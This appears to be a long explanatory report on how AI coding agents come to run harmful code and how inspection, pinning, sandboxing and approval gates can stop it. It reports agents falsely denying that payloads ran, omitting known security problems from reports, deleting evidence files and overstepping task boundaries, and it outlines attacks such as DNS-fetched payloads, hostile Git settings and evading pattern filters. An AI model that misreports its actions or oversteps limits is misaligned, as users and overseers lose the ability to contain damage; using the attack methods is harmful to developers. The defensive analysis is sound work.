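Liu and colleagues had more success with a defensive skill that described common risks. When agents could choose whether to load it, the share of cases with a risky action fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points across four models. Loading it in advance cut the share by 11 to 21 points. But agents then reacted too defensively to 22.5% of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional. The researchers also based the skill on their own benchmark's attack categories, so it would probably help less against new kinds of attack.

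### What agents report afterwards

If an agent has run something it shouldn't have, the user may still be able to limit the damage, for example by changing passwords or disconnecting the machine, but only if they find out. In the shadowing study, the payload ran in 62 trials, and the agent mentioned the security problem in its final report in 13 of them. In three of those 13 reports, the agent said the code had not run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. So at most 10 of the 62 reports disclosed the problem without denying that the code had run.

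Only some of the agents that failed to report the problem had missed it. Across each full trial, including after the payload had run, agents identified the shadowing in 28 of the 62 affected trials and expressed at least some concern in 46. Only 13 reports mentioned the problem, so at least 15 agents that had identified it, and at least 33 that had expressed concern, left it out.

Agents' reports normally leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with logs from 5,115 sessions and finds that the average report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a full list would be unrealistic. The agents in the shadowing study had been asked to process data, and their reports were mostly about that task. Some agents may also have judged the payload too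 trivial to mention, since it was only a harmless marker. A payload that stole credentials would be worth mentioning, but it might also be harder to notice.

The false denials are worse than silence in one respect. When an agent says it found a malicious file and did not run it, it implies that the user doesn't need to act. A user who is told nothing may still investigate if something odd happens later.

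An agent's false report misinforms the user, but it need not be a deliberate lie. In the *APEX-Harm* run where Sonnet 5 read the helper too late, its final answer denied having run the mail-forwarding code and gave the reason "I never loaded the mail tool", but the mailbox showed the forwarded message. Sonnet 5 may well have been right that it had not loaded the mail tool itself, but the script contacted the mail server directly. The agent seems to have inferred what happened from its own tool calls instead of checking the mailbox.

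Agents often make other kinds of false statements in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Most of these claims probably have nothing to do with security. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69% overstated how well the work had gone, and about 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken. But users can only challenge what they notice, and they are much more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that a hidden program has run. Misreported actions could therefore make up more than 4% of agents' false claims.

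Checking the workspace afterwards is not a reliable substitute for an honest report. Agents deleted the payload's marker file in 6 of the 62 affected trials and overwrote it in 4. GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker in one trial and saved its summary of the data over it in another. In one trial where the payload never ran, a check that looked only for a file at the marker's location wrongly recorded an attack, because the agent had written its own report there. Yang, Lu and colleagues could tell these cases apart because their monitor kept its record where the agent could not change it.

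## What can run without having been read?

Some harmful programs would still run even if an inspector opened every file, understood every line and refused every command it recognised as harmful. An inspection covers particular files at a particular time, and code can arrive later, change afterwards or start before the inspection begins. A compiled program can also differ from the source code that the inspector read. Security researchers found several such gaps in widely used coding agents during 2026. Most have a specific remedy, which rarely involves improving how the agent reads code.

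### Code that arrives at run time

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), of Mozilla's 0DIN security team, asked whether someone who controls only a public code repository could take over a developer's machine without putting malicious code in the repository. They built a project with ordinary setup notes and a package that would not work until it was initialised, and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent installed the package, hit the error and ran the command suggested in the error message. That command started a script, which looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses) and executed the text as a command. This opened a connection through which an attacker could control the machine with the developer's permissions. The terminal showed two routine lines about setting up the platform.

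A readable script in the repository fetched text from a DNS record and ran it, so a careful reader could see that it handed control to whoever managed the record, whatever the record contained. Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that, because the payload itself was never in the repository, no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch this. Their article describes a single demonstration, so we can't tell from it how often an agent would fall for the trick.

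An inspector that recognises the pattern still faces a hard decision, because many legitimate installers also download and run code. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including whatever its scripts fetch. That would help, but a server can return harmless text to the first request and something else to the second. The record's owner can also change it at any time without the change appearing in the project's history. Inspecting fetched code works only if the agent saves the code, then reads and runs that same copy.

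Cutting off the network is a more reliable remedy, since a script with no connection can't fetch anything. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) recommends limits on outgoing traffic, along with sandboxing and narrower permissions. In this attack the payload arrived through a name lookup, so a block on web traffic alone would have let it in. A broader block would have stopped the attacker's remote control, but not a payload that deleted files. Developers eventually need the network to download packages, so a practical compromise is to allow downloads from known package registries and then remove network access before any of the downloaded code runs.

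### Code that changes after the check

An unpinned dependency is the simplest example of code that changes after someone has reviewed it. The project specifies the latest version of a package, or whatever is on a certain branch of a repository, so the same install command can fetch different code the day after a review. Red Hat (2026) warns of this problem with plug-ins for Claude Code, whose updates may have no fixed version and no check of their contents. A single malicious commit (a saved change to the code) reaches everyone who installs the plug-in while that commit is on the default branch.

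Lasting approvals increase the risk of running unread code. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill delivered working ransomware. After a single approval from the user, the skill could download code and open network connections without another prompt. Such an approval covers even code written after the user gave it.

The usual remedy is to pin the dependency to a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the contents of some files. With a good hash function, any change to the files gives a different string, and nobody can practically construct a second set of files with the same one. The check is then

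$$h(\text{files about to run}) = h(\text{files inspected})$$

and the agent refuses to run the code if the two sides differ. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, already identifies each commit by a hash, so plug-in marketplaces can review one commit and tell agents to install exactly that one.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four major agents had implemented only half of this check. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from Git but did not verify which commit they received. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version. The user only needed to have installed a plug-in that the marketplace had reviewed and pinned correctly, and did not have to click on anything.

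AIR sells protection for agent add-ons, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the remedy confirms that the flaw was real and simple. *Plugin4Shell*, a news article for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), describes the remedy as one extra line of code that checks which commit is on the disk after the download and stops if it isn't the pinned one. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes. Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it was retiring Gemini CLI. The marketplaces could not have fully solved the problem, since the agent looks up the pinned version on the user's machine. AIR notes that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plug-ins only from hosts that reject misleading names, but this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI's users.

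A hash detects changes only in the content it covers. Codex, for example, makes the user review a project's hooks before they can run, and stores a hash of each hook's definition so that a changed definition needs a new review. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that the hash leaves out the scripts that the definition refers to. If a hook's definition is "run `check.sh`", somebody can rewrite `check.sh` without changing the hash. So the hash has to cover everything that was inspected, including dependencies of dependencies. A file can also change between the hash comparison and the launch if another program can write to the workspace. Running the code from a read-only copy prevents this.

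Pinning keeps out security fixes as well as malicious changes, so somebody has to review each new version and update the pin. If the reviewer missed a payload in the pinned version, the hash will still match and the payload will run.

### Code that runs before anyone can look

When a user opens an unfamiliar project, many coding agents first ask whether the user trusts the folder. Nizry found in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that older versions of Claude Code could run a project's commands before the user had answered. At startup, the agent ran Git in the background to get information about the project. Git reads settings from a hidden folder inside the project, and some of those settings can name a program for Git to run. By mid-December 2025, Anthropic had fixed the problems Nizry reported. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' editors had much the same flaw several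 years earlier.

The problem resurfaced on 1 September 2026, when Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line agents, all involving Git settings that came with a project. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), four still had no fix at publication. The hostile command ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without a permission prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent it ran before the user accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in. In goose, it could run before the program had contacted its model at all, so even a perfectly careful model could not have prevented it.

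These attacks work only if the project arrives with its hidden Git folder intact, for example in a shared archive or on a USB stick. An ordinary clone, which is how most developers copy a project from GitHub, does not include the attacker's settings. The flaws are therefore less dangerous than the list of affected products suggests, but they show how easily a harmless-looking command can start another program. Anthropic's security documentation gives `git status` as an example of a read-only command that Claude Code runs without asking. The command is normally read-only, but a hostile setting can make it run any program.

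This route can be closed without asking the model to read anything. grith, a security vendor, opened a hostile project with Git configured in three ways. Clearing the dangerous setting on every call stopped the attack, while Git's default configuration and a widely recommended safeguard from 2022 did not. But this approach deals with one setting at a time, and Git has many. Nizry describes how Anthropic stopped running `git status` before the trust prompt in one release, but attackers could then get in through other Git commands. Manifold later found the original startup behaviour again in a version from June 2026. A more general rule is for the agent to run nothing that uses the project's settings until the user has accepted the trust prompt.

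Even with that rule, Datadog's researchers found that a project could run code after the user trusted its folder but before they typed a first request. In Codex, a project's settings could start a local tool server, which is an ordinary program on the developer's machine, as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, the settings could change where the system looked for programs, so that the agent's own call to Git started a file from the project instead, much like module shadowing. Neither route needed a response from the model or an approved shell command.

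Anthropic does not necessarily consider this kind of behavior a flaw. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that the company declined a similar finding because, under its security model, trusting a folder means consenting to the project's entire configuration. The position is coherent, since any tool that runs project settings needs the user to accept the risk at some point. But a user who wants the agent to check an unfamiliar project must first trust that project, and its code may already have run by the time the agent can read anything.

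The user has two sensible options. Datadog advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no valuable credentials, and treating the trust prompt like a request to run the project's setup script. Alternatively, the user can start the agent in a different, trusted folder and have it read the new project as plain text, without running Git or any other tool there. The hostile settings are readable, so the agent could find them this way, but it might miss some. Datadog lists hooks, skills, editor tasks, environment variables and several other places where a project can cause code to run, and notes that a reviewer has to check them all because an attacker needs only one.

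### Programs that differ from their source

An agent can also read the right file, in time, and run something else. Python, for example, saves time by keeping compiled copies of modules and loading a copy instead of translating the source again. By default, it checks that the copy records the same modification time and size as the source file, but does not compare the contents. If an attacker can write to the workspace, the agent might read a harmless source file and then run a harmful compiled copy. This is more misleading than the compiled helpers in *APEX-Harm*, which an agent has reason to suspect because it can't read them.

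The best-known large-scale case involved SolarWinds, which makes network management software. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, reported in 2021 that attackers had put a program on SolarWinds' build system. When the system began compiling the product, the program replaced a source file with an altered version and restored the original afterwards. Developers who read the stored source would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the compiled update and distributed it, and thousands of customers installed it. Checking the update's hash would not have helped them, because they received exactly the file that SolarWinds had published.

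Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a deeper version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Compilers, the programs that produce compiled files, are usually written in the language that they translate. Thompson's attack has three stages:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the system's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this.
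2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it puts both changes into the new copy.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once, installs the result and restores the original source.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But anyone who compiles the compiler's source with the installed compiler gets another altered compiler, which also adds the back door to the login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect a user from tools they have no reason to trust.

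Building a program from the inspected source is still the right remedy in most cases. It would have protected a SolarWinds customer who had the source and a clean machine to build on. The user then has to trust the compiler instead of the compiled program, but an attacker who has planted a helper script in a project rarely controls the compiler as well. Where the stakes justify it, two parties can build the same source separately and compare the results byte for byte. This requires a reproducible build, one that gives identical output every time, which many projects don't have.

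The same idea can expose Thompson's attack. David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile that source again. If the final output matches what the suspect compiler produces from its own source, a hidden change could have survived only if the second compiler contained it too. Few coding tasks call for this much effort. Before running somebody's Python helper, an agent usually needs only to delete the saved compiled copies and refuse any compiled file that has no source.

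### Why no inspector can judge every program

All the gaps so far are about which code runs, and when. But even if the inspector has the complete program in advance, and exactly that program runs on tools that work correctly, no procedure can reach the right verdict on every program.

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives a modern example of such a property, "This agent only accesses approved APIs" (APIs are the interfaces through which programs use a service).

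*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which can be adapted to a coding agent. For any harmless calculation $C$, one can write a program that runs $C$ and then deletes the user's files. The program deletes the files if $C$ finishes, but never reaches that step if $C$ runs forever. So an inspector that could always tell whether such a program deletes files could also always tell whether a calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

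Fred Cohen, who carried out some of the first research on computer viruses in the 1980s, proved a similar result about them. Suppose a perfect virus detector $D$ exists. Somebody can then write a program $P$ that runs $D$ on $P$ itself and does the opposite of the verdict:

$$P \text{ spreads} \iff D(P) = \text{"not a virus"}$$

If the detector flags $P$ as a virus, $P$ does nothing, so the verdict is wrong. If the detector clears $P$, $P$ spreads, so the verdict is wrong again. No detector can therefore be right about every program.

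Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, adds that if a program performs a forbidden action, anyone who watches for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching, and no other checkable evidence, can certify every safe program. The paper's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Deciding whether this program is safe means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which was unsolved when the paper appeared in November 2026.

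These theorems rule out a total guarantee from automated code review, as *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) points out. They don't determine how often a reviewer will be wrong in practice, so they don't show that inspection is hopeless. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that their version sets no minimum on the average error rate. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is only partly reassuring, since attackers don't write random programs. But they rarely need anything as exotic as Goldbach's conjecture, because agents often miss a readable payload.

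An inspector can also refuse any program it can't understand, rather than judge it safe or harmful. Amer and colleagues prove that a checker can block every forbidden output of a language model, including forbidden programs, but that when no algorithm can decide the rule exactly, it must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. This may matter little in practice, because nearly all of those outputs could be programs that nobody would want to run.

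The practical drawback of refusing unclear scripts depends on how many harmless ones the inspector can't understand. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 scripts are harmful. The inspector can't reach a conclusion about 8 of the harmful scripts and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, and it judges the rest correctly. If it runs the scripts it is unsure about, 8 harmful ones run. If it refuses them, no harmful scripts run, but it also refuses 10% of the harmless ones. About nine in ten of its refusals are then false alarms, and a user who sees this may start to override them.

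There will be fewer false alarms if the work doesn't require obscure code. A script that prepares a table doesn't need to run encoded text, load a compiled file or contact a server. An agent can refuse all three and lose little, and perhaps write its own short script instead. Pérez-Acle makes the related formal point that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

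A time limit removes the theoretical obstacle but doesn't help much. If a program can run for at most a million steps, the inspector can always find out what it will do by simulating every step. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, no method that is always correct can be much faster than simulation.

### Controlling actions instead of predicting them

Monitoring a running program is easier than inspecting it beforehand, because a monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a rule against certain named actions, such as connecting to an address outside a short list, if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. This holds whether the code arrived late, changed after the check or came from an altered compiler, so in principle containment covers every gap in this section.

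A sandbox has to contain the program that starts the code, as well as the code itself. The Git settings flaws got past the agents' sandboxes because the agent program itself called Git outside the sandbox. Willison (2026) describes an "external sandbox" design, in which the agent stays outside and the code it executes runs inside. This protects the machine from a hostile script the agent chooses to run, but it would not stop a hostile Git setting if the agent also called Git on the project from outside. For an unfamiliar project, it is safer to put the agent, the project and every background command in the same disposable machine.

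The limits also have to suit the task, and users often lack the information to set them. Li and colleagues note that the standard for agent skills gives a skill no binding way to declare which files and network addresses it needs. A user can put a skill in a sandbox, but can't easily tell whether the sandbox is tight enough. The same skill may run in isolation on one service and with the user's full permissions on another.

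A monitor can enforce only rules about actions, and some harm involves no forbidden action. For example, somebody could alter a helper script that calculates a company's cash position so that it gives a wrong figure. The script would still read and write only the files it should, so a sandbox wouldn't stop it. Finding the error requires reading the code or checking the figure.

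## How deep an inspection is affordable?

A model can now read half a million lines of code once for about $20, so an agent could often afford to read everything a command will run. But a single cheap reading may miss a lot, and in a large project the false alarms can cost more than the reading. How deeply the agent should inspect depends on how likely the next layer of code is to be harmful and how much damage it could do.

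### Six levels of depth

The table divides inspection depth into six levels. The sizes are illustrative running totals. Each price is for one reading by Claude Opus 5.5, assuming about ten tokens a line and the rate of $4 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Level | What the inspector reads | Lines so far | Price so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Command | The text of the command | 1 | Under $0.001 |
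| 2. Script | The file that the command names | 300 | $0.01 |
| 3. Local code | Workspace modules and settings that affect the run | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| 4. Direct dependencies | Packages that the project itself asks for | 70,000 | $2.80 |
| 5. Transitive dependencies | Packages that those packages load, and so on | 500,000 | $20 |
| 6. Compiled files | Programs with no readable source | No line count | Mainly tools and time |

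The command alone can reveal an obvious deletion, but `python prepare_data.py` looks the same whatever the script contains. Opening the script would expose the payload in the readable helpers of *APEX-Harm*. Module shadowing requires the third level, because the danger is in another file in the same folder. Hooks and Git settings that start programs also require the third level.

Going from the third level to the fifth means reading a hundred times as much code. Most of the extra code is in packages written by strangers, but thousands of other projects may use the same ones, so someone else may already have read them.

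Compiled files can appear at any level. In *APEX-Harm*, compiled helpers appeared at the second level. An agent can decompile such a file, rebuild it from source or refuse to run it.

### Reading 500,000 lines

At 400 lines an hour, the top speed the Cisco study recommended, a person would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, to read 500,000 lines.

At ten tokens a line, a model would read 5 million tokens. These are the input prices at Anthropic's published rates, which are half as much for batch jobs that can wait:

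| Model | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, in prompts of up to 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.25 |

Ten tokens a line is a rough guess. Anthropic warns that its newer models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text than earlier ones, which could raise Fable's price from $40 to as much as $54.

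The model's output costs extra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a wait of 232 seconds before the model starts its answer at the highest effort setting, and a speed of 103 tokens a second. Fable can take in only a million tokens at a time, so the inspector has to split the tree. Suppose it sends 50 requests of 100,000 tokens each and gets a 1,000-token report on each. The job takes about 3.4 hours if the requests run one after another, or about four minutes if they all run at once. If the model reasons at the same speed during the wait, the reasoning and reports total about 1.2 million output tokens. At $40 per million, they cost about $50, more than the reading.

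A single pass is also much less thorough than the reviews that produced the best detection rates. Opus 5 found about 72% of the bugs in CRBugBench, at about $3 for each change it reviewed, but a $20 reading of the whole tree can't be assumed to find a similar share. Reviewing the tree in 400-line pieces would cost about $3,700 at $3 per piece, or about $110 at the nine cents that Opus 5.5 cost per Django patch.

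### How large are real dependency trees?

Dependency trees grow quickly because each package brings its own dependencies. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that the average npm package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. By then, installing an average package meant trusting about 80 others.

Newer counts vary widely between languages. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted the direct and transitive dependencies of 50 popular packages from each of ten registries. The average was 84 for npm, 80 for Java's Maven, 29 for Rust and 10 for Python. The npm average is almost the same as in 2018, but the two figures can't be compared directly because Arafat included development tools, which Zimmermann and colleagues mostly left out.

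Whole projects can have far more dependencies. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined the dependency lists that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten languages. JavaScript projects averaged 1,143 dependencies, Rust projects 558 and Swift projects 77. These lists omit everything beneath a dependency whose version GitHub can't determine, so they probably undercount, especially for Python and Java.

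An inspector can't judge how much there is to read from the number of packages alone. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) measured 39 Python utility libraries, which together brought in 88 packages and 1.46 million lines, or about 16,600 lines per package. A modest Python application could plausibly use 30 packages, which would be about 500,000 lines at that average. The line count covers only Python files, so it leaves out compiled code.

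At the upper end, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured 48 open source projects that together could build and run an AI system. The projects contained 82.6 million lines of their own code and brought in 11,508 transitive packages with another 309 million lines. Reading those packages once would cost about $12,400 with Opus 5.5. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 380 years of full-time work.

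### When does an inspection pay for itself?

An inspection is worth its cost when

$$p \times d \times L > c + f \times D$$

The left side is the expected loss that the inspection prevents. Here *p* is the chance that the code is harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *L* is the loss if the code runs. The right side is what the inspection costs: *c* is the cost of doing it, *f* is the false alarm rate and *D* is the cost of a false stop, such as the time a developer spends finding out that nothing is wrong. (Strictly, false alarms occur only on harmless code, so the last term should be multiplied by 1 − *p*, but this hardly matters when *p* is small.)

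Suppose a harmful script would cause a loss of $200,000, and an inspection costs 50 cents and catches 70% of harmful scripts. If 1% of harmless scripts also trigger a false stop costing $20, that adds about 20 cents per script, for an expected cost of 70 cents. If one script in 10,000 is harmful, the inspection prevents an expected loss of $14, so it is worthwhile. If one in a million is harmful, it prevents an expected loss of only 14 cents and isn't worth it. The break-even rate is about one in 200,000.

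Nobody knows *p* exactly, but it is often enough to know whether it is above or below the break-even point. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that about 20% of the skills listed in one public registry were malicious in early 2026, so an unknown skill from that registry was clearly worth inspecting. For a fixed version of a package that thousands of projects have used for a year, *p* could plausibly be below one in a million.

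There are two easy ways to overstate the left side. One is to use a reviewer's recognition rate for *d*, which should be the product of the success rates at all four steps, from finding the file to holding back the command. That product was about 0.21 in the module shadowing study, which would put the example's break-even point at one in 60,000. The other is to include in *L* the harm that a sandbox would prevent anyway. If a sandbox stops 80% of the loss whether or not anyone inspects the code, *L* is $40,000, and with the original 70% detection rate the break-even point is one in 40,000.

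The rule can also lead to too little inspection. Under it, avoiding an expected loss of $14 is worth $14, but a small company might be willing to pay more than that to avoid a small chance of bankruptcy.

An inspector can choose a depth by applying the rule to one level at a time, using the chance that the harm lies in the new level and the extra cost of checking it. Deeper inspections produce more false alarms because every extra package can trigger one. For a tree of 30 packages and 500,000 lines, one Opus reading costs $20, and a 1% false alarm rate per package adds $6. With the same detection rate and loss as before, the reading is worthwhile if the chance that the tree contains something harmful is above about 1 in 5,400.

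For a JavaScript project with 1,143 dependencies, false alarms can be the main cost. The most accurate npm detector in Guo and colleagues' tests wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless packages. At that rate, the project would get about 17 false alarms, costing about $340 at $20 each. Better accuracy or a record of packages that somebody has already cleared would reduce this total, but a cheaper model would do little.

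### Checking the same code more than once

If each check finds a share *d* of the faults and the checks fail independently, then *k* checks together find

$$1 - (1 - d)^k$$

But checks often miss the same things, as the eight models in the security benchmark did. The table shows the result for checks with a 70% detection rate, first if they are independent and then in two less favourable cases. In the middle column, every check misses the same 20% of the harmful programs, and the checks fail independently on the rest.

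| Number of checks | Independent misses | 20% invisible to every check | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% | 70% |

In the earlier example, with one script in 10,000 harmful, each percentage point of detection is worth 20 cents. If a second check also costs 70 cents, including its false alarms, it is worthwhile in the first two cases, where it prevents an expected loss of $4.20 or $1.75. A third independent check prevents another $1.26, but only 22 cents if 20% of harmful programs are undetectable by any check. Two checks are therefore often reasonable, but a third needs some evidence that it can catch harmful programs the others miss, as running the program in a sandbox might.

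Repeating a check can also produce different false alarms. Yang, Fu and colleagues ran SkillGate three times on the same 1,500 harmless skills. It flagged 7 skills in one run, 24 in another and 20 in the third. In total it flagged 26 different skills, about seven of them in all three runs. Blocking a skill after any alarm would have stopped 1.7% of the harmless ones. Requiring three alarms would have reduced that to about 0.5%, but would also let more malicious skills through. The runs took place over three weeks, so a change to the model may explain some of the variation.

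These changing verdicts also mean that if an agent can resubmit a blocked file until it passes, some harmful files will eventually get through. A gate should store its first verdict on a file and let only a person or a more thorough check overturn it.

### Using a cheap filter first

SkillGate saves model time by sending a model only the parts of a skill that look suspicious. It first compares the text with 530 patterns, such as a command that decodes hidden text and runs it, or a path to saved cloud credentials. If nothing matches, it accepts the skill without calling a model. Otherwise it takes up to 500 characters on either side of each match and sends as many as 20 excerpts to a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. The model labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious, and SkillGate then allows it, warns the user, quarantines it or blocks it.

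Yang, Fu and colleagues tested this on the 1,500 harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that they describe as hand-crafted. They also tried the patterns and the model separately:

| Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Skills sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Patterns, then the model on excerpts | 76.9% | 1.1% | 540 |
| Model on every skill | 80.4% | 1.8% | 1,650 |

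The patterns flag far too many harmless skills to work as a gate by themselves. Adding the model removes nearly all of these false alarms, but it also clears some malicious skills that the patterns had caught. The combination cut the tokens sent to the model by 77%, from 3.02 million to 0.70 million. Checks took 0.8 seconds on average, or 0.14 seconds if no pattern matched.

At Opus 5.5's rate, that saving is worth about half a cent per skill. Sending every skill to the model caught 3.5 percentage points more of the malicious ones than using the filter did. If one skill in 10,000 is malicious and the possible loss is $200,000, the extra detection is worth 70 cents per skill. The additional false alarms cost about 13 cents per skill, at $20 each. On these figures, the filter is better only when fewer than about one skill in 50,000 is malicious. This comparison is rough because 3.5 points is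 about five skills in the test, and results varied from run to run. It still suggests that saving a large percentage of tokens can be a poor reason to read less of an unfamiliar file.

The filter is also easier to evade than the results suggest. The test assumed attackers who didn't know about SkillGate, but its patterns are public. An attacker can rewrite a skill until no pattern matches, and the filter will never send it to the model. Sending the model a random sample of unmatched skills would make this evasion less reliable. When a user installs a skill from the command line, SkillGate combines and checks the package's Markdown files, so it apparently wouldn't read a payload in a separate script.

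### Storing and sharing the result

If an inspector stores each result under the code's hash, it only needs to read code that is new or has changed. Looking up a stored result takes almost no compute.

Reusing inspection results within a single task brings modest savings. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) studied four combinations of agent and model on 300 programming tasks. Agents often retrieved code that they had already retrieved in full, and this repeated reading accounted for 5% to 11% of the cost of a task. In Claude Code, about half of the repeated reading happened because a subagent, a helper with its own transcript, had read the code but passed only a summary back to the main agent, which then read the code again. An inspection result stored in a fixed format could spare the main agent from rereading a file just to learn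 whether it was safe.

Sharing results between projects saves much more. If 1,000 projects use the same tree, a $20 reading costs each of them two cents, and 1,250 hours of human reading comes to 75 minutes per project. The projects can also share the work of clearing false alarms.

Mozilla's cargo-vet applies this idea to Rust packages. A reviewer records that a version of a package meets a stated standard, and other projects can import the record if they trust the reviewer. A reviewer who has approved one version can review the next by reading only the changes. cargo-vet identifies packages by name and version instead of by hash, which works because the Rust registry doesn't let publishers change a version after releasing it.

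Reviewing a small number of packages could cover much of a typical dependency tree, because so many projects depend on the same ones. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting the 1,500 npm packages that others depend on most would cut the number of unvetted packages behind an average install tenfold, from about 80 to about 8, and that vetting 4,000 would cut it 25-fold. They also estimated that one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would add more than 100,000 changed lines to review. A person would need 250 hours to read those lines, while the input for Opus 5.5 would cost about $4 if it read only the changed lines.

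A stored result is only as reliable as the inspection that produced it, so it should record how deep the inspection went, who or what carried it out, and when. Developers can then request a new inspection when better models appear. The hash also has to cover every file that the verdict depends on, such as a script and the helper it calls. Sharing results also spreads mistakes: if a reviewer approves a package with a hidden payload, every project that relies on the approval may run it. For widely used packages, a second, different kind of check is therefore worth the expense.

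An agent can also avoid inspecting a dependency by replacing it with a small piece of its own code. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* describes 44 replacement modules that a developer built with the help of language models, using only Python's standard library. The median module was 31 kilobytes, compared with 700 for the median original library and its dependencies. About 30 of the 44 ran at least half as fast as the originals. Replacements for compiled code were much slower, by a factor of at least 300 for encryption in pure Python. Somebody still has to review the new code, and it may not work as a direct substitute for the original. One replacement passed only 7 of 36 tests that people had written for the original, because its specification had allowed different names and ways of calling it.

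## Who or what should hold a command back until it has been checked?

Some agents in the module shadowing study identified the danger and ran the code anyway, so it matters who or what controls the gate. The gate can belong to the agent itself, a person, a second model or a fixed rule. Each works from different information:

| Holder of the gate | What it has to go on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
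| The agent | The whole conversation, the files it has opened, its own reasoning | Each time it chooses an action |
| A person | The text of the prompt, and whatever they remember of the task | When a permission prompt appears |
| A second model | A shortened record of the session and the proposed action | When an action isn't already allowed |
| A fixed rule | The text of the action, and anything its author programmed it to look up | Before every action it covers |

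### The agent itself

The agent usually has the most information, but it also has a task to finish. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pressures an agent to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The paper comes from OpenAI, which uses the argument to justify a separate reviewer, but other evidence supports the argument. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, 2026), agents received vague instructions for operating software systems, and 55.8% to 67.8% of runs overstepped at least one boundary. The agents were barely less likely to take an action when there were signs that it would have wide effects.

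Showing the agent what a command has done helps, but the agent doesn't always undo the damage. *Shall We Approve?* includes 102 tasks in which the user asks for a project tool to be run and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With no approval step, 71.6% of runs ended in harm. This fell to 35.3% with YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of file changes after each command and lets it undo them. The two set-ups used different harnesses, so YoloFS may not explain the whole difference. With YoloFS, only 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent undid changes ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

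On the SABER benchmark, 21.2% of YoloFS runs ended in harm, slightly more than the 19.7% of runs without any approval step. The harms in SABER include leaked credentials, which undo cannot reverse.

### A person who answers prompts

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users do object to some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

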